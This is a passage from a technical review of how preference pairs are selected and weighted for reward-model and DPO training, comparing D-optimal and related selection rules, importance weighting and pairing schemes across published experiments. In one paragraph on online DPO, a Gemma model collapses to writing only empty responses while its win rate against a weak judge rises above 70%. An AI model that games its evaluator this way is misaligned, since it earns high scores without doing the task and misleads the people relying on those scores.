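The most useful pairs are close in reward and far apart in features. The label variance q(1 − q) is 0.25 for two equally good responses, 0.197 for a reward difference of 1 and 0.018 for a difference of 4. With the same feature difference, a pair of equally good responses therefore provides about 14 times as much information as a pair with a reward difference of 4. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares an uninformative pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. Doubling the feature difference,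 with q unchanged, quadruples the information.

This reasoning assumes that the noise in a label depends only on the reward difference. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also answer unreliably when two items are so different that there is little basis for comparing them. In their model, the noise grows with each item's distance from the user's ideal, so the best pairs are a moderate distance apart. A developer who maximises feature differences under the standard formula may therefore collect the answers people are least sure about.

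### D-optimal, G-optimal and balanced designs

With several parameters, the total information is a matrix, so a selection rule has to reduce it to one number. D-optimal selection maximises the matrix's determinant, which shrinks the volume of the region of plausible parameter values. G-optimal selection minimises the largest variance among the model's predicted reward differences.

A balanced design gives every pair, or every response, an equal share of comparisons. It suits short lists. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) uses a running example in which 303 students in Vienna compared six universities in all 15 possible pairs. The design was balanced except that 91 students overlooked the comparison of Paris with Milan.

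In classical statistics, a balanced design, which compares every pair equally often, is D-optimal when each response has its own score and nothing suggests in advance which responses are better. D-optimal means that the design maximises the determinant of the information matrix. Under these conditions, every comparison has the same label variance, and renaming the responses leaves the problem unchanged. The logarithm of the determinant is a concave function of the share of comparisons given to each pair, so averaging an unbalanced design with all its renamed versions never lowers the determinant. This average is the balanced design, so no other design has a higher determinant.

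If the developers already know roughly how good the responses are, D-optimal selection favours close pairs. Take the earlier three-response example, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, but give each response its own score so that the model is realizable. The D-optimal design spends 47% of comparisons on each of the two pairs with a reward difference of 1, and only 6% on the pair with a difference of 2. Yet a balanced design needs only about 5% more comparisons to reach the same determinant. (These shares, and the worked example below, are new calculations.)

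Balance becomes impractical for long lists, and it ignores the features that responses share. Active selection has more to gain in that setting.

### D-optimal selection for reward models

Shen and colleagues applied D-optimal selection to neural reward models. They use the inputs to the network's final layer as the features φ, compute the information from them, and retrain the whole network after each batch of labels.

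They compared eight selection rules on HH-RLHF, with responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. In each round, each rule selected 125 to 1,000 pairs from 22,500 candidates, 45 for each of 500 prompts. Existing reward models labeled the selected pairs. They then measured how well the new reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was.

D-optimal selection gave better results than the other rules for the same number of labels, both in its basic form and in a version that also counts information from earlier batches. Its results also varied less across five random seeds. Small batches with frequent retraining worked best. Comparing responses to different prompts improved every rule, especially the one that chooses pairs whose winners are hardest to predict.

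On a two-dimensional test problem, D-optimal selection chose varied points and often compared many of them with the same one. Selecting pairs by largest predicted reward difference repeatedly compared extreme points with many others. The rules produced very different pair proportions, even though they all started from the same kind of pool.

The experiments show that D-optimal selection can reduce the number of labels needed when a small network learns from good embeddings. Shen and colleagues suggest that the method works because the embeddings are already close to features in which the reward is linear, and note that the method depends on those features being informative. They did not train a language model on the resulting rewards.

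### Why D- and G-optimality can waste labels

Both criteria measure only how uncertain a reward difference is. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that a reward model often only needs to identify the better response. Suppose the plausible range for one pair's reward difference is 1 to 5, and for another pair's it is −0.2 to 0.3. The first range is wider, so G-optimal selection would collect more labels for that pair, even though its winner is already clear and the second pair's is not.

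Their greedy rule scores each pair by

(half-width of its confidence interval) − |estimated reward difference|

The score is positive only if the interval includes zero. Zhao and Jun compare this rule with a greedy G-optimal one on d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small reward difference ε and the others a difference of 1. The G-optimal rule keeps labelling all the pairs until the hardest one is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. Their rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

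They tested the greedy rule on HH-RLHF, with embeddings from Gemma 2 2B and a linear reward. They labelled 50 pairs at a time and averaged the results over 50 runs. The rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than all five baselines, which included random selection, D-optimal selection and selecting the pairs closest to a tie. D-optimal selection did well early and then improved slowly, while near-tie selection started slowly and caught up later.

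In another test, the reward models picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged their choices. Zhao and Jun's method beat every baseline on average, but its lead over D-optimal selection was small and some confidence intervals included zero.

In DPO, the size of the reward difference determines how much probability the policy should move, and that size can still be very uncertain when the winner is obvious. The criterion also still depends on a correct model. Zhao and Jun state that their setting is realizable, meaning that one true parameter vector generates every label.

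### Building a whole dataset actively

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses active selection to build entire preference datasets. For each prompt, 30 open models each write a response, and an ensemble of small reward networks estimates each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection rule picks two responses, a language model judges them, and the ensemble retrains on all the labels collected so far before the next batch of prompts.

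The team used each rule to build a dataset from the roughly 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset. The table shows the improvement over that model's starting scores, which were 0.506 on average across four benchmarks and 0.290 on RewardBench 2.

| Selection rule | What it picks | Benchmark gain after DPO | RewardBench 2 gain as a reward model |
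|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that could each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A safe favourite and its toughest rival | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | One response that could be the best and one that could be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible reward difference | 0.120 | 0.339 |

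For DPO, random selection beat the three established rules. For reward modelling, InfoMax, the rule closest to classical experimental design, beat random selection by only 0.019, just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. They conclude that reducing uncertainty and finding the best response are both poor goals for building a preference dataset.

With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by the two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, gave better results than 60,000 selected at random. Reward models gained less, needing about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match training on a full dataset built without active selection. Random selection did much better with IPO and with SimPO, another variant of DPO, than with DPO itself, but only on large datasets.

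Generating 30 responses per prompt also costs far more than generating two, so the method saves money only if labels are the main expense. Each rule changes which responses appear in the dataset and how often they are compared with each other, so we can't use these results to separate the effect of pair proportions from that of text quality.

### Random selection in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* compares random selection with an active rule that picks the prompts where the policy's responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The table shows how often the trained models beat their starting points on the harmlessness task, averaged over three seeds.

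| Judge | Model | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork reward model | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Skywork reward model | Gemma 2B | 73.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random selection. According to the paper, a selection rule adds little because the policy's own responses are already varied and relevant.

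Active selection made training more stable when the judge was weak. Under random selection with two weaker reward models as judges, Gemma 2B's accuracy on general benchmarks fell on average by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with the other, because some runs collapsed. Under active selection, it barely changed. A collapsed model could still have a high win rate. In one set-up, Gemma ended up writing only empty responses while its win rate rose above 70%.

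The study covers one active rule and models of up to 7 billion parameters. The rule prioritizes pairs with large predicted differences, where the label variance is low, so the results provide little evidence about D-optimal selection.

### When active selection misleads

The information formula assumes that the model is realizable, meaning that only its parameters can be wrong. If the model is misspecified, the fitted parameters depend on the pair proportions. Active selection then favours proportions that give a precise estimate, whether or not that estimate leads to a good policy.

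Consider one prompt with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 3 and 0. The policy is

π(y) ∝ exp(θψ(y)),  ψ = (1, −0.8, −1)

Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability 1/3 and the expected reward is 4/3. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Because β = 1, the implicit rewards are θψ plus a constant. Response 2 is the best, but it has almost the same feature as response 3, the worst.

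The information in a comparison is σ(θv)(1 − σ(θv)) · v², where v is the difference in ψ.

| Pair | Difference in ψ | True reward difference | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0.5 | θ that fits this pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.8 | −2 | 0.81 | 0.67 | −1.11 |
| 1–3 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 2–3 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15 |

D-optimal selection starts with pair 1–3. Response 1 wins 73% of these comparisons, which moves θ towards 0.5, where the predicted rate σ(2θ) equals σ(1). Pair 1–3 remains the most informative at every θ between −1.26 and 1.26. An early run of identical labels could push θ outside this range and cause another pair to be selected for a while, but θ settles near 0.5 as labels accumulate. G-optimal selection makes the same choices, because with one parameter the variance of every prediction is proportional to the variance of θ. Using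 the true label variances instead of the predicted ones doesn't help either, since pair 1–3 is still more than twice as informative as pair 1–2.

At θ = 0.5, the three responses have weights of exp(0.5) = 1.649, exp(−0.4) = 0.670 and exp(−0.5) = 0.607, which add up to 2.926. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 56.4%, 22.9% and 20.7%. The expected reward is 0.564 + 3 × 0.229 = 1.251. This is lower than before training, and the best response has lost almost a third of its probability.

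With equal shares, the minimum of the DPO loss satisfies

1.8(σ(1.8θ) − σ(−2)) + 2(σ(2θ) − σ(1)) + 0.2(σ(0.2θ) − σ(3)) = 0

At θ = 0 the three terms are 0.685, −0.462 and −0.091. Their sum is positive, so training lowers θ until it stops at −0.073. The probabilities there are 30.3%, 34.6% and 35.1%, and the expected reward is 1.341. The gain is small because no value of θ gives an expected reward above 1.357. RLHF with the true reward and the same β would reach 1.344.

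The problem would not show up in comparisons from the selected dataset, because the model trained only on pair 1–3 predicts that pair's win rate perfectly, and after 10,000 comparisons the standard error of θ is only 0.011. Zhao and Jun's rule would not detect it either, because it counts all three winners as settled once the data rule out θ = 0. The model then predicts that response 1 beats response 2 in 71% of comparisons, but it actually wins 12%.

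Equal shares do not guarantee in general that DPO moves the right way. In this example, if pairs 1–2 and 2–3 have the same share, DPO moves the wrong way once pair 1–3 exceeds 39% of comparisons, which is not far above one third. Equal shares work here because they match the pairs that the uniform reference policy would produce, and drawing pairs from the reference policy brings DPO close to RLHF when the trained policy stays near the reference.

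### Importance weights and a random share

A developer can select pairs actively and still aim for the result of a different set of proportions. The first step is to state a target distribution over pairs, such as equal shares or the pairs that the reference policy would generate. Each comparison's loss then gets the weight

(pair's share in the target) / (probability of selecting the pair)

On average, the weighted loss equals the loss under the target distribution. The weights resemble those used for near-duplicate responses, but depend on how the developer selected the pairs rather than on how similar the texts are.

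Reweighting cannot make up for pairs that were never selected. In the example, D-optimal selection leaves out pairs 1–2 and 2–3, so the developer also needs to choose some pairs at random. Suppose 20% of each batch consists of random pairs, with all three equally likely, and the rest comes from D-optimal selection. Pair 1–3 then makes up 86.7% of the data and the other two 6.7% each. To give all three pairs equal influence, the developer would weight pair 1–3 by 0.38 and each of the others by 5.

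| Collection and fitting | Limit of θ | Standard error after 10,000 comparisons | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal selection only | 0.50 | 0.011 | 1.251 |
| 20% random, no weights | 0.41 | 0.011 | 1.268 |
| 20% random, importance weights | −0.073 | 0.019 | 1.341 |
| 20% random, win rates estimated first | −0.073 | 0.014 | 1.341 |
| Balanced, one third each | −0.073 | 0.010 | 1.341 |

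Without weights, more than 91% of each batch would have to be random before θ moved the right way. Including random pairs makes the weights possible and limits their size. If a fraction ε of the data is drawn at random from the target distribution, no weight exceeds 1/ε, and the variance is at most 1/ε times that of a fully random dataset of the same size. For ε = 0.2, the variance is at most five times as large, the same factor as keeping only the random pairs.

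In the example, importance weighting needs about 3.7 times as many comparisons as a balanced design for the same precision, because the active selection rule used most of the labels on a pair that has only a third of the weight in the target. Importance weighting makes more sense when the rule selects the pairs that matter most for the target.

### Estimators with a fixed target

Part of the variance from importance weighting comes from chance differences in how often each pair turns up. A developer can remove this part by estimating the three win rates first and then fitting θ with equal weight on each pair. The fit then needs 1.8 times as many comparisons as a balanced design, down from 3.7 times. With only three pairs, dividing by each pair's actual share in the data instead of its selection probability gives the same result.

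Real datasets rarely repeat a pair, so a model has to predict the win rates, and its errors could bias the result. The scores that Frauen and colleagues propose for ranking language models include a correction for such errors. For each possible comparison on a prompt, the correction is

(S/π) · J · (Y − μ)

S is 1 if the pair was labelled and 0 otherwise, π is the probability of selecting it, Y is the label, and μ is the predicted win rate. J is how much the score changes per unit change in that win rate. Rarely selected pairs get larger corrections, so the average is right as long as every pair has some chance of selection and the selection probabilities are known or well estimated.

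The variance of the correction grows as 1/π, so cutting a pair's selection probability π from 50% to 5% multiplies its contribution to the variance by ten. Frauen and colleagues warn that very small probabilities make the estimates unstable. They suggest limiting the weights, which reduces the variance but can bring back some bias.

In simulations with 1,000 prompts, the correction reduced the error in Borda scores from 0.38 to 0.15. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores 94% of the time with the correction and 17% without it. Another simulation compared versions of the estimator with and without the assumption that the data follow the Bradley-Terry model. Making this assumption improved accuracy when the data followed the model exactly but reduced it when they did not.

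Active selection can be used with a fixed target. Frauen and colleagues derive the selection probabilities that minimise the total variance of their scores. For a two-way comparison, the probability is proportional to the standard deviation of the label times the size of J, divided by the square root of the label's cost. They also set a minimum probability for every pair and suggest mixing in some random selection. With the same labelling budget, active selection gave a mean squared error 4% to 15% lower than random selection did, depending on the type of score, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

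Frauen and colleagues did not use their method to train a policy. For DPO, a developer would have to apply the correction to the training loss, using a separate model to predict the win rates. The developer would also need to record each pair's selection probability when collecting the data. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring pairs gives every other pair a probability of zero, so the developer must include the random share from the first batch.

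## Pairing responses from a pool: which contrasts train best

A developer with a reward model can score every response in a pool but must still choose which ones to pair. The usual rule is to take the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) call this the conventional practice in *Finding the Sweet Spot* and note that five responses per prompt already bring large gains. Developers still use the rule. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the LLM-jp-4 team sampled four responses per prompt, scored them with gpt-oss-120b, and paired the top scorer with the bottom one. The team dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

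### One pair out of ten

Five responses form ten possible pairs. If the responses are labeled A to E in order of score, best-against-worst pairing uses only A–E. The other nine pairs get no weight, so the policy is never trained on B, C or D.

Over many prompts, the rule makes wide contrasts common and narrow ones rare. Take two responses at the 90th and 10th percentiles of what the model writes for a prompt. With pools of five, such a pair is 5.1 times as common as under random pairing, while a pair at the 60th and 40th percentiles is 12.5 times rarer. In general, a pool of n responses multiplies a pair's frequency by

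½ n(n − 1) · gⁿ⁻²

where g is the gap between the two percentiles, written as a fraction. With a pool of 200, even the 90th–10th pair practically disappears, and almost all the data contrasts extremes.

The rule also affects the labels. A reward model scores the same two responses the same way every time, so the higher-scoring one is always labeled as preferred, even if people would prefer it only 60% of the time. No finite difference in implicit reward matches a win rate of 100%, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the difference grows, until training stops.

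Leaving out nine pairs can be harmful if the policy is misspecified. In the active-selection example, with true rewards of 1, 3 and 0, best-against-worst pairing compares only responses 2 and 3. The policy can favour response 2 over response 3 only by favouring response 1 even more. With Bradley-Terry labels, response 1 therefore takes almost all the probability, and the expected reward falls from 1.33 to 1.00. In the earlier example, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, the same rule raises the best response from 33% to 87%. (These are new calculations, with β = 1.)

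### Pools of up to 400 responses

Xiao and colleagues tested how results change as the pool grows. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and first fine-tuned the base versions on example conversations. Each model answered UltraFeedback prompts, the ArmoRM reward model scored the answers, and the team used DPO to train each model on pairs of its own scored answers. They measured the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions.

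With best-against-worst pairing, the instruction-tuned Llama's win rate rose from 45.2% with 5 responses per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

The team then generated 200 responses per prompt and selected seven: the best, the worst, and the five with scores closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations (SD) above and below it. They trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. The table shows the win rates, in percent, when the best of the 200 was the chosen response.

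| Rejected response | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 2 SD | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |
| Mean + 1 SD | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| Mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| Mean − 1 SD | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Mean − 2 SD | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| Worst of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| No preference training | 7.5 | 23.8 | 6.9 | 17.6 |

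Rejecting the response two standard deviations below the mean score worked best for all four models. If scores follow a normal distribution, only four or five of the 200 responses score lower. Skipping those responses raised the instruction-tuned Llama's win rate by 5 points.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. Pairs of the best and worst responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy. They also argue on theoretical grounds that the score gap between the extremes grows with the pool, so the logistic function of the gap flattens out and the learning signal fades. This is less convincing because the DPO loss contains only implicit rewards, and the reward model's scores only determine which responses are paired and which one is preferred. A simpler possibility is that the worst of 200 responses often has an obvious defect, which the policy can learn to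 avoid without learning much else.

They recommend pairing the best response in the whole pool, as the chosen one, with the worst of five random responses, as the rejected one. They use the worst of five to approximate the point two standard deviations below the mean, although for normally distributed scores it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below. With this rule, results improved as the pool grew from 5 to 200 responses, apart from a slight drop for the instruction-tuned Llama between 100 and 200. The rule also worked with a different reward model, Skywork.

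### Moderate margins and high scores

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that training on the widest contrasts gives worse results. The team started from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, the Tülu 3 model before preference training, and collected responses from it and 16 other open models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each response from 0 to 9. For each pairing rule, the team built a dataset of about 30,000 pairs, ran DPO and averaged the results over six sets of benchmarks.

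Pairs with a reward margin of 2 or 3 did best, beating pairs with a margin of 1 by 1.3 points on average and pairs with a margin of 4 or more by 5.4 points.

High absolute scores had a larger effect. The team kept the distribution of margins the same and compared pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 with pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. Training on the high-scoring pairs produced a model that did better by 9.4 points on average, and by 17.1 on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts. So a pair scored 9 and 7 was more useful than a pair scored 3 and 1.

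In a combined experiment with 14,000 pairs, the gains were smaller. Adding moderate margins raised the average by 0.45 points, adding high scores raised it by a further 1.36, and pairing the model's own responses with other models' responses added 0.65. When He and colleagues repeated the separate tests with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, moderate margins and high scores again gave better results.

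The margin result may partly reflect which models wrote the rejected responses. Phi-3-mini averaged 3.6 on the judge's scale, while the other models averaged between 5.5 and 7.1, so Phi-3-mini probably wrote a disproportionate share of the rejected responses in pairs with margins of 4 or more. A policy trained on such pairs can learn to avoid one model's habits without learning what makes an answer good.

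### Differences that don't matter

A large margin is more useful if the two responses are otherwise alike. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, built this idea into a score for each pair, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

DCRM = (σ(m) − ½) / (e + d + 1)

Here m is the reward margin. The edit distance e is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other, and d is the absolute difference between their log probabilities under the reference policy. With the reward model used here, ArmoRM, margins are only a few hundredths, so the numerator is close to m/4. If one pair has three-quarters of another's margin and half its distance, it therefore scores about 1.5 times as high.

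Huang and Goyal trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT on 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Across datasets, the average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the margin alone and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances.

They then replaced best-against-worst pairing with a rule that picks the pair with the highest DCRM. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates.

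| Source of the responses | Llama 2: original pairs | Llama 2: DCRM pairs | Llama 3.2: original pairs | Llama 3.2: DCRM pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the model itself | 22.4% | 22.4% | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| Five from Mistral 7B | 15.5% | 17.4% | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B | 14.1% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The first two rows compare rules applied to the same pools. For Llama 3.2's own responses, the new rule reduced the margin by 15%, the edit distance by 18% and the difference in log probability by 47%, and the result improved. In the last row, the original dataset had one response per model, while the new rule chose from five responses per model. That also raised the margin, so Huang and Goyal warn that this comparison isn't strictly fair.

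Similarity alone is not enough for choosing good pairs. Removing the margin from the formula for Llama 2's own responses lowered the win rate to 14.8%, not far above the untrained model's 12.6%.

### Chosen responses and rejected responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Their first results cover a single training step in which each response's probability can change independently. The slope of the DPO loss implies that a response gains probability if it wins more often than the policy predicts. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the policy learns about good responses faster when they appear more often in the data.

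The main theorem assumes that the chosen and rejected responses in a pair are statistically independent. Let P_w(y) be the share of chosen responses that are y, and P_l(y) the share of rejected ones. The data then contain A chosen over B in proportion to P_w(A)P_l(B), and B chosen over A in proportion to P_w(B)P_l(A). The odds that A wins are

[P_w(A)/P_l(A)] / [P_w(B)/P_l(B)]

which is a Bradley-Terry model with the reward log(P_w(y)/P_l(y)), whatever the labelers' actual preferences. An unrestricted policy trained with DPO therefore ends at

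π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · (P_w(y)/P_l(y))^(1/β)

The same policy minimises

KL(π‖P_w) − KL(π‖P_l) + β · KL(π‖π₀)

so training pulls it towards the chosen responses, away from the rejected ones and back towards the reference policy.

If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the trained policy reproduces the distribution of chosen responses. A smaller β makes it overshoot that distribution. Suppose 60% of chosen responses contain emojis, compared with 40% of both the rejected responses and the reference policy's responses. With β = 1 the trained policy uses emojis 60% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it uses them 99.95% of the time.

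The formula doesn't prove that rejected responses matter less than chosen ones, because both enter the ratio symmetrically. Pan and colleagues conclude from it that the chosen responses set a ceiling on quality, and they argue that two sets of rejected responses will give similar policies if they differ only where chosen responses are rare. But a response that makes up only 1% of chosen responses and 0.01% of rejected ones has a ratio of 100, which β = 0.1 turns into a factor of 10²⁰.

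Independence is also a strong assumption. Suppose every comparison is between A and B, and A wins 73% of the time. A then makes up 73% of chosen responses and 27% of rejected ones. The formula gives a reward difference of 2, but DPO learns a difference of 1. Best-against-worst pairing also breaks the assumption, because both responses come from one pool and the same two responses never appear with their labels reversed.

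### Tests with five levels of quality

Pan and colleagues tested the claim on the same Tülu 3 starting model as He and colleagues. They collected five responses to each prompt from several sources, scored them with a Skywork reward model, and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. Filtering left 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, another public dataset. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates, averaged over three runs. Before preference fine-tuning, the model scored 12.7%.

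| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

On UltraFeedback, raising the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. Per unit of change in reward score, raising the chosen response had about five times the effect of lowering the rejected one on UltraFeedback, and about 3.5 times on Open Assistant 2.

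On UltraFeedback, three of the five benchmarks (AlpacaEval, MMLU and IFEval) improved at every step as the rejected response got worse. Pan and colleagues say that results show no steady trend as the rejected response changes, which is true of Open Assistant 2 but not of these three UltraFeedback results.

In this experiment, raising the quality of the chosen response also widens the margin. To separate the two effects, the team built six more datasets from UltraFeedback. Two of them kept another dataset's chosen responses and changed the rejected ones.

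| Mean score of chosen response | Mean margin | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Widening the margin with identical chosen responses added only 1.4 or 0.8 points, while using better chosen responses at similar margins added 8.7 or 7.1. The rejected responses also improved in the second comparison, but the swaps suggest that this had little effect.

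Xiao and colleagues' grid supports the same conclusion. They kept the margin at two standard deviations and moved both responses in each pair upwards. For the instruction-tuned Llama, the win rate rose from 38.8% with the chosen response at the mean to 43.7% at one standard deviation above it and 47.8% at two. Both base models also improved at each step, but the instruction-tuned Mistral's win rate fell at the last one.

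### Supervised fine-tuning as a comparison

Another theorem by Pan and colleagues covers online DPO with fixed chosen responses and rejected responses freshly sampled from the current policy. For any policy, the gradient of its log probability averages zero over its own samples. When implicit reward differences are small, the rejected responses therefore have almost no net effect of their own, and the gradient is approximately that of

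(β/2) · [ −average log π(chosen response) + (β/2) · KL(π‖π₀) ]

The first term is the loss for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and the second is the usual KL penalty.

The experimental results were broadly consistent with this. On UltraFeedback, this form of online DPO reached 37.6% on AlpacaEval, and plain supervised fine-tuning on the best responses reached 35.8%. On Open Assistant 2, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%.

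On UltraFeedback, supervised fine-tuning without any rejected responses produced 97% of the gain from ordinary DPO on best and worst responses. On Open Assistant 2, it produced 73%. Supervised fine-tuning uses no pairs, so most of these models' gains could have come from imitating better text rather than from the proportions of pairs.

### Adding the model's own responses

Pan and colleagues also replaced 10% or 20% of the UltraFeedback pairs with partly on-policy ones. For each selected prompt, they sampled eight responses from the starting model and paired the highest-scoring one with the original chosen response.

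| Mean score of original chosen responses | No on-policy pairs | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | 34.5% | 39.4% | 39.2% |
| −4.18 | 25.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |

They conclude that on-policy responses amplify good data but do not make up for poor chosen responses. The effect varied by benchmark. Using 10% on-policy pairs with the better data raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, from 80.8% to 82.2%, but lowered the TruthfulQA score from 58.6% to 56.7%.

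The gain on the weaker data may be smaller than it looks. The starting figure of 25.8% matches the result for low-quality chosen responses in the earlier table, but a mean score of −4.18 corresponds to the medium level, which reached 26.7%. Pan and colleagues also describe the new responses as rejected, yet their published algorithm labels a new response as chosen whenever it scores higher than the original. Some of the gain could therefore come from better chosen responses rather than from the data being on-policy.

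He et al. found that training on pairs of one on-policy response and one from another model scored 1.4 points higher than using only other models' responses, and 2.6 points higher than using only on-policy responses. Mixing sources helped only when either one could supply the preferred response. In that case, the average score across three benchmarks was 29.4. The average was 23.4 when the on-policy response was always preferred and 15.9 when it was always rejected, which was below the model's score of 16.9 before preference fine-tuning.

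That collapse seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' online experiment, where the policy's own responses were also always the rejected ones. The difference may be that Pan and colleagues kept resampling the rejected responses, so the direct effect of those responses on the gradient averaged out, while He and colleagues used a fixed set of low-scoring responses from the starting model. DPO could keep lowering its loss on that fixed set by making anything that resembled the model's own writing less likely.

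### Different ranges of quality

Xiao and colleagues found that the choice of rejected response could change a win rate by more than 20 points, while Pan and colleagues found changes of at most 3, possibly because the two studies tested different ranges of rejected-response scores. If the scores in Pan and colleagues' pools were spread like five draws from a normal distribution, their rejected responses ranged from about 0.3 standard deviations above the medium level to 1.3 below it.

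The closest points in Xiao and colleagues' table are the mean and one standard deviation below it. Between those points, the win rate changed by 0.8, 0.1, 0.0 and 2.8 points for the four models, in line with Pan and colleagues' results. The large losses occurred when the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one or was the worst of a large pool. With 400 responses per prompt, the instruction-tuned Llama's win rate was again nearly the same at the mean (48.2%) and one standard deviation below (48.3%), but it was 28.4% at two standard deviations above and 42.0% for the worst response.

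The range of quality therefore seems to explain most of the disagreement between these two studies, though the conversion between their scales is rough because one pool came from a single model and the other from several. Differences in who wrote the rejected responses are a more likely reason that He and colleagues' widest margins did so badly. The range of quality does not explain that result, because their pools held only eight responses per prompt.

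*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) isolates the effect of the rejected response more strictly. For each model size, all variants share the same prompts, chosen responses, starting model and training schedule, and differ only in how the rejected responses are produced. But changing that method still changes the text and quality of the rejected responses along with the pairs.

### Separating proportions from quality

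A pairing rule changes several things at once. Suppose the scores in a pool of five responses follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.7 with true quality. Moving from random pairs to best-against-worst pairs raises the chosen response's average score from 0.56 to 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the average margin from 1.13 to 2.33 standard deviations. It also cuts the share of pairs in which the rejected response is truly better from about 25% to about 8%. These figures are new calculations. Any of these changes could produce a better policy, so developers can use the experiments to choose a pairing rule but can't attribute the gain to pair proportions.

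Changing only the preference labels can have a large effect. Huang and Goyal trained Llama 3.2 in two separate runs on the same pairs, each with one response from Gemma 2 9B and one from Mistral 7B, so the pair proportions were identical. In one run, a reward model picked the winners, and in the other, Gemma's response always won. The labels differed for roughly 30% of the pairs. Llama 3.2's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 14.2% before training to 20.0% with the reward model's labels, but fell to 10.3% with the fixed ones. However, its ArenaHard score was slightly higher with the fixed labels.

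A cleaner test of pairing would keep the same chosen and rejected responses and only rematch them. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B, with equal scores, and two poor ones, C and D, also with equal scores. A and C are long, and B and D are short. One dataset pairs answers of similar length (A with C, B with D), and the other pairs long answers with short ones (A with D, B with C). The score margins and the number of times each response wins or loses are the same in both. If only the overall shares of chosen and rejected responses mattered, as in Pan and colleagues' formula, the two datasets would train the same policy.

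## Selecting and mixing whole preference datasets

Rematching responses changes the pairs within each prompt. Developers also decide how much of a dataset goes to each kind of prompt, such as coding, maths or everyday advice, and how much comes from each source.

If every prompt had its own parameters, a prompt's share of the data would affect only how quickly and precisely the model learned it. Because prompts use the same parameters, training has to balance errors on one kind of prompt against errors on the others.

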